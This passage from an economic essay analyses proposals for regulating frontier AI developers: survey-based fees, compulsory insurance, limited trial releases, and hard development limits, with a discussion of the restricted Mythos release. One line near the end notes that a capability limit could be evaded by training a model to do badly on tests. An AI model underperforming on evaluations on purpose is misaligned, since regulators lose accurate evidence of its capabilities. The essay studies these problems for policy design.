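The theory also assumes that respondents care only about their survey payment, but a developer also cares about its fee. Suppose the agency charges a developer $2bn times the share of respondents who answer "above" plus $0.2bn times the share who answer "below". With 100 respondents, a developer that answers "above" instead of "below" raises its own fee by $18m. If it believes the risk is above 5 percent, it gains 0.20 points by answering "above", so it loses money by answering honestly unless each point is worth at least $90m.

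The payment per point must therefore be about five times the part of the fee that depends on the answer. If one scale of fees covers five training runs, the payment rises to $450m per point. If the developer's answer alone set the fee for one run, the developer could keep $0.8bn in profit by posing as a low type, so the payment would have to be about $4bn per point.

At $90m per point, a respondent who honestly answers "above" gains about $36m if the evidence proves strong and loses $62m if it proves weak. No professor would accept those terms, but the agency could use this rate for developers and a far lower one for independent experts, since the experts have no fee of their own to keep down.

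A larger survey reduces a developer's incentive to lie. With 1,000 respondents, a developer's answer changes the fee by only $1.8m, and $9m per point is enough to deter lying. But an honest answer has the same small effect, so the fee hardly reflects what the developer knows.

Trout's other remedy is to leave a developer's answers out when calculating its own fee. The developer then saves nothing by understating the risk, but it can raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating. Trout counts this as an advantage because it makes developers less likely to cooperate to keep fees low, but it still gives them a reason to lie. A developer with four rivals that gains 10 cents from each extra dollar they pay would make $7.2m by falsely answering "above", so keeping it honest would take about $33m per point.

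Excluding the developer also means the regulator doesn't get the private estimate it wanted. The fee now depends on other people's estimates, so if outsiders can't tell a low type from a high type, both pay $0.92bn and both release.

Exclusion does not prevent a pact either. If five developers with high private estimates all answer "below", each saves $72m because of the other four answers. They would still gain from the pact unless each point were worth about $360m. Any of them could do better by breaking it, but companies that deal with each other for years may find ways to enforce a promise. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. Developers might not need to meet, since each can guess which answer suits the industry.

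### What nuclear operators paid for

A government can cover catastrophic losses without pricing the risk, as the United States did with nuclear power. Utilities were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory private cover with a government indemnity for larger losses. The government set its indemnity fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed figure. As Trout observes, an operator could lower this fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely.

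His own proposal could repeat this mistake. If the fee depends only on the computing power used in training, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one for a run of the same size. A developer's safety research might lower all fees after the next survey, but its rivals would benefit equally. To reward care, the survey would have to collect separate risk estimates for models with different safeguards, and an agency would have to check which safeguards each developer used.

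Private nuclear insurers did better, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025). American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers that employs nuclear engineers, inspects each plant and adds surcharges based on what it finds. Its ratings of the plants correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

Premiums can also reveal what insurers believe. A 1981 study calculated that nuclear premiums implied one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation, while the leading government-commissioned study had estimated one every 20,000 years. Some of the difference may have been a margin for uncertainty, since insurers charge more when they are unsure, but a review of actual incidents in 1992 found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

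### How insurers find out about their customers

Like a regulator, an insurer doesn't know how risky a developer's model is, but it loses its own money if it misjudges the risk. Suppose a developer wants $2bn of cover, and the expected claim is $20m if it is low-risk and $200m if it is high-risk. An insurer that can't tell the two types apart has to charge the weighted average, $92m. Unless a low-risk developer is very risk-averse, it won't pay $92m to cover an expected claim of $20m. It drops out, leaving only high-risk developers, and the premium rises to $200m, a process economists call *adverse selection*.

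Compulsory cover keeps the low types in, and a choice of deductibles can then separate them from the high types. (The deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays.) Here is the expected cost to each type of two possible policies:

| Policy | Low type | High type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $150m premium, no deductible | $150m | **$150m** |
| $60m premium, $1bn deductible | **$70m** | $160m |

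Developers at each risk level prefer a different policy, and the insurer makes an average of $10m per developer. It loses money on high-risk developers and recovers it from low-risk ones, so a competitor could attract only the low-risk developers by charging them less.

The insurer can also get information by inspecting the developer. If it sells $2bn of cover to a high type at the low type's fair price, it loses $180m on average. With a 40 percent chance of facing a high type, it could spend up to $72m to find out which type it faces. The same calculation gives only $3.6m for a $100m policy. This fits what insurance insiders told Trout, that policies above roughly $100m receive disproportionate attention.

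Britain's Insurance Act 2015 also requires a business buying insurance to disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, including what a reasonable search would have uncovered, so a developer can't protect itself by failing to look. If it deliberately conceals something, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium. If it was careless and the insurer would have charged more, the insurer can reduce the payout in proportion. A high-risk developer that paid $20m instead of $200m would then recover only a tenth of its loss. American law generally lets insurers cancel a policy over a material misstatement, but outside marine insurance it requires buyers to volunteer less information.

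This duty would certainly cover bad test results, but it is less clear whether it covers an employee's private guess of 10 percent. Cancelling a policy also leaves accident victims unpaid, so compulsory insurance laws often require the insurer to pay the victims but let it reclaim the money from the customer. A developer that has just caused a disaster may have no money left to repay the insurer.

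An accurate premium can also change the decision to release. A high type with $8bn to lose expects to pay $0.8bn under unlimited liability, less than the $1bn it earns from release. Release remains profitable if it also pays the average premium of $92m for $2bn of cover, but not if it pays the accurate premium of $0.2bn. The accurate premium does less to deter a developer that sincerely but wrongly puts its risk at 1 percent. That developer also pays $0.2bn for cover, but it expects to lose only $0.08bn of its own $8bn, for a total cost of $0.28bn.

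### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also make customers careless, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (he says it did not fund the research), examines when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can help most where companies took too little care before they were insured. He finds that this describes frontier AI developers, mainly because they are racing for market share, underinvest in safety research that rivals can copy, and have optimistic founders. He thinks the largest developers' inability to pay for accidents is a smaller problem.

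Optimism makes it harder to interpret a developer's choice to buy insurance. Under adverse selection, dangerous companies would want the most cover. But cautious people often buy insurance and take more care, while overconfident people do neither. Trout is unsure whether companies behave this way. If they do, a regulator that treats a request for insurance as a sign of danger will suspect the more careful developers.

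According to Trout, insurers prevent losses best when they specialise in one industry, cover a few large customers and face little competition. Competition discourages an insurer from researching safety, because rivals can offer its newly safer customers a lower price. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have the best record. Clear, strict liability also helps, because an insurer may find it cheaper to hide evidence than to prevent accidents when liability depends on proving negligence. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers sometimes hired lawyers who hid damaging information for clients. An AI insurer that did the same would make a developer's private risk estimate harder to discover.

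Trout thinks insurers price recognised dangers fairly well, even with little data. In 2017, cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of their premiums, despite the NotPetya attack, which caused $3bn of insured losses. This shows that they charged enough overall, helped by policies that excluded many catastrophes, but not that they could tell a careful company from a careless one. Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, standard commercial policies typically included terrorism cover at no extra charge.

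### Exclusions and compulsory cover

Insurance brokers described a similar situation with AI in 2025. Few policies mentioned AI, but brokers generally expected existing cover to pay for ordinary failures such as false answers and copyright claims. As AI losses grew, more insurers began adding exclusions to their policies, a practice Trout thought could spread quickly. But Weil notes that Lloyd's underwriters now back cover for losses from chatbot errors, and that some cyber insurers cover security failures caused by AI.

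A regulator learns almost nothing about a particular developer from an exclusion, because the insurer has declined to price the risk. Trout expects that under a broad mandate with coverage limits of around $100m, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest developers would meet the requirement through insurers they own, which have little reason to question the developers' estimates.

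Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy cover, for named catastrophes and with limits of $2bn or more, and would bar them from using an insurer of their own. His conversations with insurers suggest that some would sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but that cover much beyond $500m would probably be unavailable. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does, and so learn more of what developers know.

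Those quoted rates suggest that an early premium would be a rough signal of risk. In the running example, an accurate rate would be 1 percent for a low type and 10 percent for a high type. A rate of 6 to 10 percent might reflect real danger or only the insurer's uncertainty. Weil welcomes the extra charge for uncertainty because a developer can reduce it by making its models easier to evaluate. This gives safe developers a reason to disclose information, provided the insurer can verify it.

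Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could price differences in risk between AI companies' technologies. Their evidence from cyber insurance suggests that premiums would instead depend on a company's size and sector. Trout replies that such premiums would still discourage developers from releasing too much too fast, and that insurers could refuse cover to developers without certain safeguards. This is a reasonable defence of compulsory insurance as a restraint, but in making it Trout largely concedes that the premium wouldn't reveal a developer's private estimate of risk.

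Critics also worry that private insurers would displace public regulators before governments had built up their own expertise, or would lobby to limit developers' liability. Trout cites a study that found little evidence that insurers had a large influence on the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. He takes the worry about displacing regulators more seriously, though he notes that insurers have sometimes campaigned for stricter rules, as they did for airbags.

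Extreme catastrophes remain the hardest case. Weil, who supports compulsory insurance, accepts that premiums won't reflect losses large enough to bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. If a disaster would cost $1tn and the insurer can lose only $2bn, its calculation leaves out 99.8 percent of the harm. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight for the risks that premiums leave out. Insurers' reports about those risks would need checking like any others. He argues that many precautions against insurable accidents, such as guarding models against theft and containing them during tests, also reduce the chance of the largest disasters.

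## Trial releases instead of taxes on stated beliefs

The accuracy of an insurance premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. A regulator could avoid relying on an estimate by letting a limited number of people use a model, watching what happens and then deciding whether to allow a full release. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that such trials work better than taxes when developers are more optimistic than the public and the regulator can't tell how optimistic each developer is. This argument appears in the May 2026 version of their paper and differs considerably from the one in the version they first circulated in 2023.

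### Two periods and two decisions

In the paper's economic model, a monopolist developer sells access to an AI system and can charge users everything the system is worth to them. Each user also harms every household, including those that don't use the system, for instance by making fraud easier. The developer may suffer as much as one household does, or not at all. Nobody knows how large the harm is.

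In the first period, the developer releases the system to some or all households. A larger release is more likely to reveal the harm. In the second period, everyone sees the results, and the developer either sells to the whole population or withdraws the system.

Society gains from a release if the system's value to users exceeds the total harm they cause with it. An unregulated developer compares its revenue only with its own share of the harm. If it bears none of the harm, it releases the system to everyone immediately and never withdraws it. Society would often prefer a small trial, because even a system that looks harmful on average may turn out to be safe.

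### Taxing harm after it happens

Suppose the developer must pay a tax equal to all the harm to households as it occurs. If the developer and society hold the same beliefs, the developer's expected profit then equals the expected benefit to society, so the developer chooses the right size of trial and the right time to withdraw.

The tax fails if the developer is more optimistic than society. Suppose there are ten households, and society expects each user to cause 0.10 of harm to every household, while the developer expects 0.02. The developer suffers as much harm as one household, so society expects total harm of 1.10 per user. For each user, the developer expects to pay 0.20 in tax and suffer 0.02 of harm itself. It would therefore release a system worth 0.50 to each user, although society expects a net loss of 0.60 per user.

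### Why a developer would feign pessimism

A regulator can instead charge for expected harm in advance, using society's beliefs. In the example, the tax would be 1.00 per user for the harm to the ten households. This is almost right, but the developer still underestimates the harm to itself, counting 0.02 where society counts 0.10. The regulator therefore adds 0.08. In general, the second-period tax per user is

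*Ns* + *x*(*s* − *d*),

where *N* is the number of households, *s* is the harm society expects each user to cause each household, *d* is the developer's figure for the same harm, and *x* is the developer's exposure, either 0 or 1. With a further correction in the first period, this tax produces the outcome society wants despite the disagreement, provided the regulator can observe *d*.

If the regulator has to ask for *d*, the developer can claim to expect 0.10 and save 0.08 per user:

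| Per user | Developer reports 0.02 | Developer reports 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax for harm to households | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Addition for optimism | 0.08 | 0 |
| Harm the developer really expects to suffer | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Price above which release is profitable | 1.10 | 1.02 |

Under this tax, a developer benefits from appearing worried about risk, unlike a developer seeking approval, which wants to look safe. The main part of the tax uses society's estimate, so a reassuring report doesn't reduce it. The report affects only the additional charge, which the regulator imposes because an optimistic developer holds back too little on its own. A developer could earn a discount by claiming to expect more than 0.10, but the paper assumes that no developer is more pessimistic than society, so the regulator would know the claim was false.

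The lie does little damage in the second period because it leads to a harmful release only if the price is between 1.02 and 1.10. With 1,000 households, the range would be 100.02 to 100.10, a difference of less than 0.1 percent. If the developer is not exposed to the harm, the addition disappears and the developer has no reason to lie about it.

The more serious problem is the size of the trial. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable full release afterwards, so it wants a larger trial than society does. The regulator has to add a further amount to the first-period tax to counteract this, and the developer can reduce that amount too by pretending to be pessimistic.

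### Limiting the first release

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set the number of users directly. In the first stage, it permits a full release if society expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Otherwise it requires a trial with a maximum number of users. In the second stage, it looks at the results and either approves the full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

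The regulator can set a maximum trial size without knowing what any developer believes. Every developer in the model wants a larger trial than society does, so each one releases to exactly the maximum. Under a tax, developers choose the size themselves, and those with different beliefs choose different sizes.

Suppose a trial with a million users would certainly reveal the harm, and one with 250,000 users, the size society prefers, would have a 50 percent chance of revealing it. Suppose also that there are two equally common types of developer, and neither suffers any of the harm. One type thinks it has a 60 percent chance of approval after an informative trial, and the other thinks it has an 80 percent chance. By the paper's formulas, the best single tax rate leads to trials of about 176,000 users for the first type and 314,000 for the second, while a limit leads to 250,000 for both. The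 tax still achieves 98 percent of the net benefit of an ideal trial. If the two types instead put their chances at 20 and 80 percent, the tax achieves 74 percent. The limit is therefore a large improvement only when developers disagree widely about their chances of approval.

In the second period, a tax works as well as the limit even when beliefs are private. The regulator charges nothing for a beneficial system and takes all the revenue from a harmful one. The paper's case against taxes also concerns those with a fixed rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues show in an appendix that a tax could match their policy if it confiscated the developer's revenue whenever the developer released to more or fewer users than prescribed, which in practice would be a limit enforced with a fine.

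### Sandboxes for banks and cars

In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tests a new product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set one up in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since copied it. Regulators in the United States and Germany have run similar programmes for self-driving cars. The March 2025 version by Guerreiro and colleagues describes these programmes as pilots within defined areas and conditions.

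These examples show that regulators can run limited trials and learn from them, but they are less informative about catastrophic risk. When a customer loses money or a car hits a kerb, the regulator gets evidence quickly and can end the trial before the damage spreads. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon could be in ordinary use for a year without any sign of that danger.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

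In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, access went to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

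Guerreiro and colleagues cite the Mythos release as support for their model. They recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about its risks to society. They say the Mythos release was designed to produce that information before wider deployment.

Anthropic said its main purpose was instead to give defenders a head start. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) likewise reported the company's warning that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers couldn't test it against their defences first. Anthropic also planned to learn from the release, and promised in the model's *System Card* (2026) to use the findings to inform the release of future models and their safeguards. But a trial in the paper changes only what people know, while Anthropic's partners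 were also repairing flaws, which makes a later release safer even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

Wider access also depended on new safeguards, which the paper leaves out. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that general release would need strong safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. In June, less than three months after the original announcement, it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with restrictions on hacking and sensitive biology (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A successor with some of the safeguards lifted went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The regulator in the paper could only have approved or withdrawn the original system.

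No regulator ordered the trial either. In the paper, a developer limits its own first release only if its share of the harm exceeds the price it can charge. Anthropic's decision therefore suggests that a real company may bear more of the harm than the paper assumes, perhaps through its reputation, or may care more about other people.

### What the developer already knows

Anthropic had used an early version of Mythos widely inside the company since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Its caution came from evidence that outsiders didn't have. The developers in the paper have no such evidence, only more optimistic beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues, who judge every outcome by society's beliefs, write that the paper's central problem is how developer and regulator can both learn about an uncertain risk, rather than how to extract hidden information.

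Under these assumptions, the regulator loses nothing by ignoring what developers believe, but it does lose something when their estimates rest on private tests, as in the running example. Suppose a trial takes up the first tenth of a model's commercial life, involves so few people that its benefits and harm are negligible, and reveals the developer's type. A low-type developer that already knows its risk is 1 percent still has to wait, which costs the public a tenth of $0.8bn, or $0.08bn. That loss may be worth accepting to avoid having to trust the developer, but an honest and verifiable report would have prevented it.

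The first stage also depends on what the developer knows, because the regulator must estimate the harm to decide whether to require a trial, and much of the evidence about a new frontier model comes from its developer. In the running example, the regulator permits immediate release at an average risk of 4.6 percent but would require a trial above 5 percent. A developer near that threshold again has a reason to understate risk, since it could avoid the trial by presenting only reassuring evidence.

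The regulator could remove that temptation by requiring a trial for every frontier model. In the running example, the public would get 90 percent of $0.48bn, or about $0.43bn, with no report from the developer. Guerreiro and colleagues favoured trials for everyone in the first version of the paper (2023), arguing that trials usually take up only a small part of a product's life. But frontier developers replace their models within months. If the trial took a third of a model's commercial life, the public would get only $0.32bn.

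### When the release can't be undone

The proposal lets a developer skip the trial if the expected benefits of release exceed the expected harm. This makes sense if the regulator can still withdraw the system later, because a full release also reveals information. Suppose that in the running example the benefits and the chance of an accident are spread evenly over the model's life, and the first tenth of a full release reveals the developer's type. If the regulator then withdraws the high types' models, the public gets about $0.44bn, slightly more than with a trial.

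But a developer can't take back published weights. Immediate release then yields only $0.08bn, because the high types' models stay in circulation. A trial on the developer's own servers, followed by publication only for the low type, still yields $0.43bn. A trial is therefore most valuable when the full release is irreversible, even if the average risk looks acceptable.

The paper overlooks the option of testing a system on a few people before making an irreversible decision about the rest. It treats an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so the regulator permits or forbids the release according to the expected harm.

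### A trial that shows nothing

A trial must also be able to reveal the danger. In the model, a large enough release produces a public signal that reduces but doesn't remove everyone's uncertainty. Accidents alone would be a very poor signal. If the chance of an accident is proportional to the number of users, a trial with 1 percent of the users has a 0.1 percent chance of an accident for the high type and 0.01 percent for the low type. After a trial without an accident, a regulator that was 60 percent confident of facing a low type would be 60.02 percent confident.

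The regulator would have to look at more frequent events, such as near misses, or have experts attack the model. What it learns would also depend on which users it chooses. Project Glasswing's partners had agreed to use Mythos for defence, so their experience could show what the model was capable of but not how criminals would use it. The regulator would learn more about misuse from a trial open to anyone, but it would also be allowing some misuse.

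The developer will usually record the results, because it runs the servers, but it also wants approval. It might delete a log or stop looking for incidents, whereas in the paper everyone observes the results. Even so, the regulator is better off than when it asks for a private estimate, because an auditor can check trial records more easily than beliefs.

### Developers that can't pay or choose riskier designs

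A limit on users works even when the developer has little money, because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, taxes on realised harm fail in both periods if they are capped at each period's revenue, even when everyone shares the same beliefs.

Taxes on expected harm do better. In the second period, they take all the developer's revenue only when the expected harm to households is larger than that revenue, and withdrawing the system is best for society in those cases anyway. The developer has nothing to gain by continuing, so it withdraws. In the first period, once the tax takes all the revenue, it can't make the developer pay for the remaining harm of each extra trial user. The developer still wants the information from a bigger trial, so it tests on too many people.

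In the 2023 version, unlike the current one, the developer also chose how novel a system to build, and more novel systems were more useful and more uncertain. Guerreiro and colleagues found that trials and approval alone were not enough. The regulator could block the worst systems after testing them, but the developer still ignored most of the harm from systems that passed, so it built riskier systems than was best for society. Mandatory trials combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even when the developer's payments were capped at its revenue.

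The abstract of Guerreiro and colleagues' September 2024 revision mentions disagreement about the risks. In the current version, from 2026, the developer starts with a finished system, so the proposed policy no longer has to influence what it builds. Neither this version nor the 2023 one combines optimistic developers with a choice of how much risk to build in. An optimistic developer would probably choose too risky a design even if it were liable, because it underestimates the damages it will owe. A regulator worried about both optimism and risky design would need some control over development as well as release, and developers also gain private information while they build.

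### American and European rules

Guerreiro and colleagues see the European Union as closer to their proposal, because the AI Act bans some uses and provides for testing in sandboxes before full deployment. They say the United States relies more on lawsuits, consumer protection and enforcing industry-specific rules after harm has occurred. They think this approach fits a world where developers know much more about the risks than regulators do.

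The contrast is weaker for frontier models. European companies can choose whether to enter a sandbox, and the EU's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models require evaluations and reports but not a limited release followed by a regulator's decision. The disclosure and audit laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require a trial either. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it stated in the system card that its own safety framework had not required the decision.

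## Hard limits on development when the regulator cannot see what the developer learns

A developer learns about a model's dangers while building it, so a rule that applies only at release comes too late to affect development. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask how a regulator should control development when it can't see what the developer is learning. They favour a hard limit, which lets the developer build freely up to a certain level and moves only when the regulator's own evidence changes.

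In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. Further development increases that benefit or harm. The developer can stop development but can't reverse it, because nobody can unlearn how to build something. The developer learns at least as much as the regulator along the way and is more willing to take risks, for instance because it bears only part of the harm.

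### A technology still in development

The running example concerns a finished model, so we extend it to cover development. Suppose each level of development is worth $1bn if the technology is beneficial. If it is harmful, reaching level *x* causes $4(eˣ − 1)bn of harm, of which the developer bears a quarter. The harm reaches $20bn at level 1.79.

A developer that puts the chance of harm at *p*, and expects to learn nothing more, builds to level ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), where the expected gain from going further equals its own expected loss. The regulator counts all the harm and prefers level ln((1 − *p*)/(4*p*)), or no development if that level is negative.

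| Estimated chance that the technology is harmful | Developer's preferred level | Regulator's preferred level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.60 | 3.21 |
| 6% | 2.75 | 1.37 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0 |

If both sides are 90 percent confident that the technology is beneficial, the developer wants to reach ln 9 (about 2.20), and the regulator wants it to stop at ln 2.25 (about 0.81).

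### Why a changing estimate is harder to deal with

If the regulator knew that the developer's estimate was either 1 or 10 percent and would not change, it could let the developer choose between building to 0.81 for free and paying $1bn to build to 3.21. The higher limit is worth $2.15bn to a developer with the 1 percent estimate and $0.57bn to one with the 10 percent estimate, so only the developer with the lower estimate would pay.

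But suppose private tests have moved the developer's estimate to 6 percent. The higher limit is now worth $1.02bn to it, so it pays the fee and builds to 2.75, twice the level the regulator would choose if it had the same evidence. The public loses $0.9bn on average, whereas it would have gained about $0.5bn under the lower limit.

To adjust the menu, the regulator would need to know which estimates were possible, how likely each was, and what each future test might show and when. The tests matter because a developer that expects a decisive result may keep building to get it. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator knows none of this. They look for the rule with the best worst-case result for the public, whatever the developer might learn and however willing it is to take risks.

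They find that asking the developer for reports can't improve this guarantee. The worst case under their rule is a developer that learns nothing the regulator doesn't already know, and so has nothing to report. The regulator also can't rely on charging for harm afterwards, as liability does, because finding out whether a technology is harmful may require developing it far enough to cause the harm.

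### Free development up to a limit

The regulator sets the limit at the level where it would stop if it ran the project itself using only its own evidence. In the example, with a 10 percent estimate, that level is 0.81. The developer pays nothing extra for each step up to the limit and may not go beyond it.

A regulator that wants revenue can also charge a fixed fee for taking part. This fee was part of the main result in the 2024 version of the paper, but the November 2025 version adds it only when the regulator values revenue. The developer pays the same fee wherever it stops, so the fee doesn't affect how far it builds. With the limit at 0.81, the regulator could charge up to $0.60bn, the profit a developer would expect if it learned nothing along the way. Learning more can't lower that expected profit, because the developer is free to ignore what it learns. A regulator that values revenue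 would also set the limit somewhat higher, since it shares in the profit.

A developer that stops below the limit reveals its concern about harm without filing a report, by doing what is best for itself. Suppose it stops at level 0.5. It could have continued without any extra charge, so it must put the chance of harm at 38 percent or more. With that estimate, the regulator would want no development at all, so it has no reason to urge the developer to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds however the developer learns. If a developer is more willing than the public to take risks, any information that makes it want to stop would make the public want to stop too.

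Subsidies weaken this signal. With a subsidy of $0.3bn per level, a developer that concludes that the chance of harm is 40 percent builds to the limit instead of stopping at a level of 0.41. A tax can instead make a developer stop too soon, as it would if the developer bore all the harm itself and so already wanted what the public wants.

Regulatory sandboxes raise a similar concern about subsidies. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds little empirical evidence on whether sandboxes are good policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite her description of financial regulators becoming cheerleaders for the innovations they had selected, and interpret this support as a subsidy for continuing.

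A developer that reaches the limit must stop, however low its risk estimate. Developers with estimates of 1 percent and 20 percent both want to build past the limit of 0.81. The regulator would let the first continue and would prefer the second to stop earlier, but it can't tell them apart, so it stops both at the limit. The low and high types in the running example would also both reach the limit. The rule can therefore reveal that a developer's estimate is very high, but not whether it is 1 or 10 percent.

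### Weak optimism

Without a limit, a developer that learned nothing would stop at 2.20, and the public would lose $1.2bn on average. Learning can make this worse. If a harmful technology gives no warning before it eventually causes a disaster, each level that passes without one makes the developer more confident that the technology is safe. The developer continues past level 3 only if it puts the chance of harm below 4.7 percent, and past level 4 only if it puts it below 1.8 percent. If its confidence grows just fast enough to meet each threshold, it stops only when a disaster happens.

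Koh and Sanguanmoo call this *weak optimism*. The developer interprets the evidence correctly and has good reason to become more confident, but not enough to justify continuing development from the public's point of view. In the example, a regulator with the same estimate would always have preferred to stop 1.39 levels earlier.

An early disaster would stop most harmful technologies, but the few that got further would do far more damage. These two effects cancel out in the example as development continues. Each further level adds about $3.6bn to expected harm and only $0.9bn to expected benefit.

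A tax of $675m per level would bring the developer's preferred level down from 2.20 to 0.81 if it learned nothing. But the tax per level stays the same while the harm from each further level grows. A developer that becomes confident quickly enough will therefore keep paying the tax and building. The table shows the average result for the public under weak optimism, with the developer's confidence growing just fast enough in each case to keep it building:

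| Highest level technically possible | No rule | Tax of $675m per level | Limit at 0.81 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −$8.8bn | −$0.6bn | +$0.2bn |
| 10 | −$22.3bn | −$1.9bn | +$0.2bn |
| 20 | −$49.3bn | −$4.6bn | +$0.2bn |

The tax helps a great deal, but the possible loss still has no upper bound. A tax of at least $750m per level would prevent an average loss in this example, but the regulator could calculate this figure only if it knew that the developer bore a quarter of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that any rule without a hard limit can do arbitrarily badly when the regulator doesn't know how willing the developer is to take risks and the potential harm grows much faster than the potential benefit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that firms may treat a tax as the price of continuing a harmful practice, which is especially worrying when the harm is irreversible.

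The losses are bounded in some cases. In one example from the paper, the public's risk aversion is 2 on a standard measure. The public's loss levels off as the technology advances if the developer's risk aversion is 1.6, but grows without limit if it is 1.4.

Koh and Sanguanmoo use weak optimism to answer OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Their objection is strongest for dangers that appear without warning. If smaller failures usually come first, a developer will often learn that a technology is harmful before it causes a disaster, and gradual release is much safer. Their worst case also requires confidence to grow at almost exactly the wrong rate. That would be a coincidence in practice, but a regulator can't rule out something close to it without seeing the developer's evidence.

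### Moving the limit with public evidence

The regulator can change the limit as it learns. If its own tests reduced its estimate from 10 to 1 percent, it would raise the limit from 0.81 to 3.21. If the tests instead raised the estimate to 20 percent, the regulator would allow no further development, though it couldn't undo what the developer had already built.

This makes public testing valuable even when the developer already knows its own type. Suppose, as in the running example, the regulator is 60 percent confident that it faces a low type. Its average estimate is 4.6 percent, so it sets the limit at 1.65. Both types build to that level, and the public gains $0.80bn on average. If a public test revealed the type before development began, the regulator could set the right limit for each type, and the public would gain $1.43bn on average. The test is therefore worth up to $0.63bn, of which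 $0.46bn comes from letting low types develop further.

Koh and Sanguanmoo contrast AI with drugs, where regulators routinely learn a good deal from controlled trials. An AI regulator may have to pay for its own evidence. It may also allow slightly more development than it otherwise would if it expects to learn from the results.

The regulator has little reason to go back on this rule. A developer can't get better terms by threatening to stop, because the regulator treats stopping as bad news and is content to let it stop. When development reaches the limit, the regulator still can't rule out that the developer is only weakly optimistic, so it has reason to keep the limit in place. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the number of possible levels is finite, the regulator would at some point be tempted to change any other rule with the same guarantee. The menu of staged releases was more fragile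 because the regulator could later use a developer's choice against the developer.

Dangers can also become apparent over time, as when a side effect takes months to appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) therefore proposes a cap on how much a developer can scale up in each period. This cap again changes with the regulator's evidence. If the developer goes more slowly than the cap allows, the public is at least as well off as if the regulator had chosen the pace. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) likewise finds that gradual adoption is best when society learns about risks over time.

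The 2026 paper describes the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. The first reason needs care, because the absence of a disaster is what produces weak optimism.

### What a limit gives up

A regulator that plans for the worst case holds back some safe technologies. In the example with the limit at 1.65, the public loses $0.76bn whenever the developer is a low type that should have been allowed to reach 3.21.

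Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the loss from caution can't be too large. If the regulator learns quickly, it soon raises the limit for safe technologies. If it learns slowly, rules without a limit can be disastrous, and even a regulator that maximises its average result would impose some limit if it were unsure enough about how developers learn and what they want. But this shows only that some limit is worth having. The limit that gives the best average result might be much higher than the one that is best in the worst case.

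The regulator could recover some of the lost value by accepting evidence it can check. It can't rely on a developer's claim that the risk is 1 percent, because a high type would gain $0.57bn by making the same claim and getting the higher limit. But if the regulator can rerun a test, it can add the result to its own evidence and change the limit accordingly. Financial sandboxes already work this way, as firms must show that a product benefits consumers before they can expand.

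A developer would prefer to submit only its favourable results. For drugs, Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend enforcing trial reporting, requiring companies to register their analysis plans in advance and looking for fraud. An AI regulator could similarly agree on tests with the developer before it runs them and require it to submit every result. The regulator would still not learn the developer's private judgement about dangers that nobody has tested for.

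The regulator must also choose what to limit. Computing power is relatively easy to count, and American and European regulators already use it in thresholds, but better algorithms let a developer build a more capable model with the same computing power. A limit on capability would track the danger more closely, but a developer could evade it by training its model to do badly on tests. A limit on users would leave internal use uncontrolled. The regulator could limit several quantities at once, and Koh and Sanguanmoo find that this gives the best guarantee if the regulator doesn't learn.

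Finally, the model includes only one developer and represents an arms race as an increase in that developer's willingness to take risks. A real company might stop because it has run out of money or a rival has overtaken it, in which case regulators could infer little about danger from its decision. Even if it stopped because it found evidence of danger, a rival that hadn't seen that evidence could keep building up to the limit.

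## Several developers reporting to one regulator

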